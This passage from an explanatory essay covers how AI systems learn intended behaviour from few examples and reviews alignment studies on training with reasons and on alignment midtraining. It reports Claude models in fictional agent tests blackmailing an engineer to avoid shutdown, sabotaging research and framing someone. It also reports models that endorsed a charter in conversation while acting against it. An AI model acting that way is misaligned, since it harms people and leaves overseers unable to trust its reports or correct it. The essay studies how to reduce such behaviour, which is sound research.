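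Words like these matter most when there are few examples. Tong and colleagues prove that an instruction's influence on an ideal learner shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, provided the examples distinguish the possible tasks. In their test, a Qwen model saw sums written with a multiplication sign instead of a plus sign. Its answers depended heavily on the sign at first, and less as the number of correct sums grew. When the wrong sign varied from one sum to the next, the model depended more on the signs as it saw more sums, so Ana's comments would need to be consistent as well as short.

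### Adding the reasons

Even a clear instruction covers only the cases it mentions, while a reason such as "Sam is busy" can extend to other cases. The strongest evidence on reasons comes from AI companies' efforts to make models behave well. Those studies try to convey a developer's intent and use thousands of examples.

Anthropic found that its Claude models, when acting as autonomous agents in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. To reduce this misbehaviour, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the company first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model did the right thing (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

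They then generated new answers to such scenarios with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty. The model still did the right thing in every answer, but was more likely to explain its choice in terms of ethics and its own values. The team removed the instruction before training on these answers, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the training examples no longer included an instruction that could account for the reasoning, so the model learned it as its own habit.

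In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model itself had no chance to misbehave. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of the improved scenarios, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader audit. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

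Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The comparison supports this, since the actions were right in both sets of scenarios. But the instructions and rewriting probably improved the answers in other ways too, such as by making them more careful or thorough, so the reasons may not account for all of the improvement.

#### When examples contradict the principles

A developer can also state principles separately from the examples. In alignment midtraining, a model trains on many documents about how it should behave before it trains on examples of the behaviour. The documents are meant to shape its prior, so that it picks the right explanation when several fit the examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) with an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages.

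The researchers gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which divides work fairly and never mentions cost. They gave other models documents about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest cost led to the same choice. Finally, they tested the models on separating cases, in which the two led to different crews. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the crew that fit the motive in its documents.

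| Motive in the documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Keep costs low | 92% | 46% |

When the examples fitted both motives, the documents largely determined which one the model learned. Replacing just 164 examples with ones that favoured the other motive undid this effect.

Baines and colleagues present the reversal as a sign that the method is fragile, but it is less surprising under Bayes' rule. Like Leo's trips on the old map, the 8,028 ambiguous examples don't favour either motive. The other 164 all favour the same one, so a learner that gives its examples due weight should reverse its conclusion. This is bad news for a developer whose data contain a few mistakes, but it also suggests that a small number of separating examples can correct a model that has learned the wrong motive.

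The models that had read about the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation after the 164 examples had changed their choices, so asking them what they had learned would have been misleading.

The documents also did little for rules that the examples never covered. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading documents about all seven raised GLM's rate of following the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as they trained on examples of the others.

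The effect also depended on the type of training. When a Gemma model learned the ambiguous task by imitating examples, having read about the charter made it follow the charter 34 percentage points more often. When the same model learned by trial and error, without writing out its reasoning first, the increase was only 8 points. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

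Baines and colleagues describe similarly mixed results from earlier work with this method. Chloe Li and colleagues found that such documents can steer what a model learns from later examples, but Korbak and colleagues found that the effects tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that their documents and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, and that the improvement in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues accept that AI companies may have better versions of the method than the public ones they copied.

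The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by combining principles with demonstrations, and Baines and colleagues found that the documents were most useful when the examples didn't contradict them. Neither study tested a single person giving a few examples. If the findings carry over to that case, Ana should attach a reason to each edit and watch for old edits that conflict with those reasons, such as one she made in a bad temper.

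### A check with separating cases

Ana could do all of this and still not know what her assistant has learned. She can find out by testing it on separating cases. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a test to a driving test. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify that an agent shares a person's values across infinitely many environments. Their proofs need much stronger assumptions than anyone can make about an email assistant, but an informal version takes only a few minutes:

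1. List the explanations that fit the examples and are still plausible.
2. Write new cases on which those explanations give different answers, changing as little as possible from one case to the next.
3. Run the system on the new cases without telling it what they are for.
4. Ask the person to judge the answers.

For Ana's first edit, the list might have four explanations. Two new emails are enough to tell them apart:

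| Why Ana shortened the email | First request to Priya | Thank-you message to Sam |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes padding everywhere | Short | Short |
| She dislikes padding in requests | Short | Full |
| She is always curt with Sam | Full | Short |
| She had already asked Sam twice | Full | Full |

Suppose the assistant writes a short request to Priya and a full thank-you message to Sam, as if Ana dislikes padding only in requests. If she thinks the message to Sam is too long, she dislikes padding everywhere, and the assistant has learned the wrong rule. Her corrected version is a good example to add because it rules out the explanation the assistant was using.

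Ana should see a short and a full version of each email side by side, in random order, and choose the one she would send. If she sees only the assistant's version, she may approve it just because it's the one in front of her, as the people who edited their wedding vows may have done.

She should also keep a few cases out of the examples so that she can test the assistant on them later. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios like those in a test improved its score on that test without making it behave better in a separate audit. An assistant trained on the email to Priya could pass that case and still mishandle an email to the next stranger.

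The check can only separate explanations that somebody has thought of. If Ana shortened the email because she was typing on her phone, the assistant could write both new emails exactly as she wants and still miss the reason. Adding a few of her recent emails, picked at random, may reveal explanations that aren't on the list.
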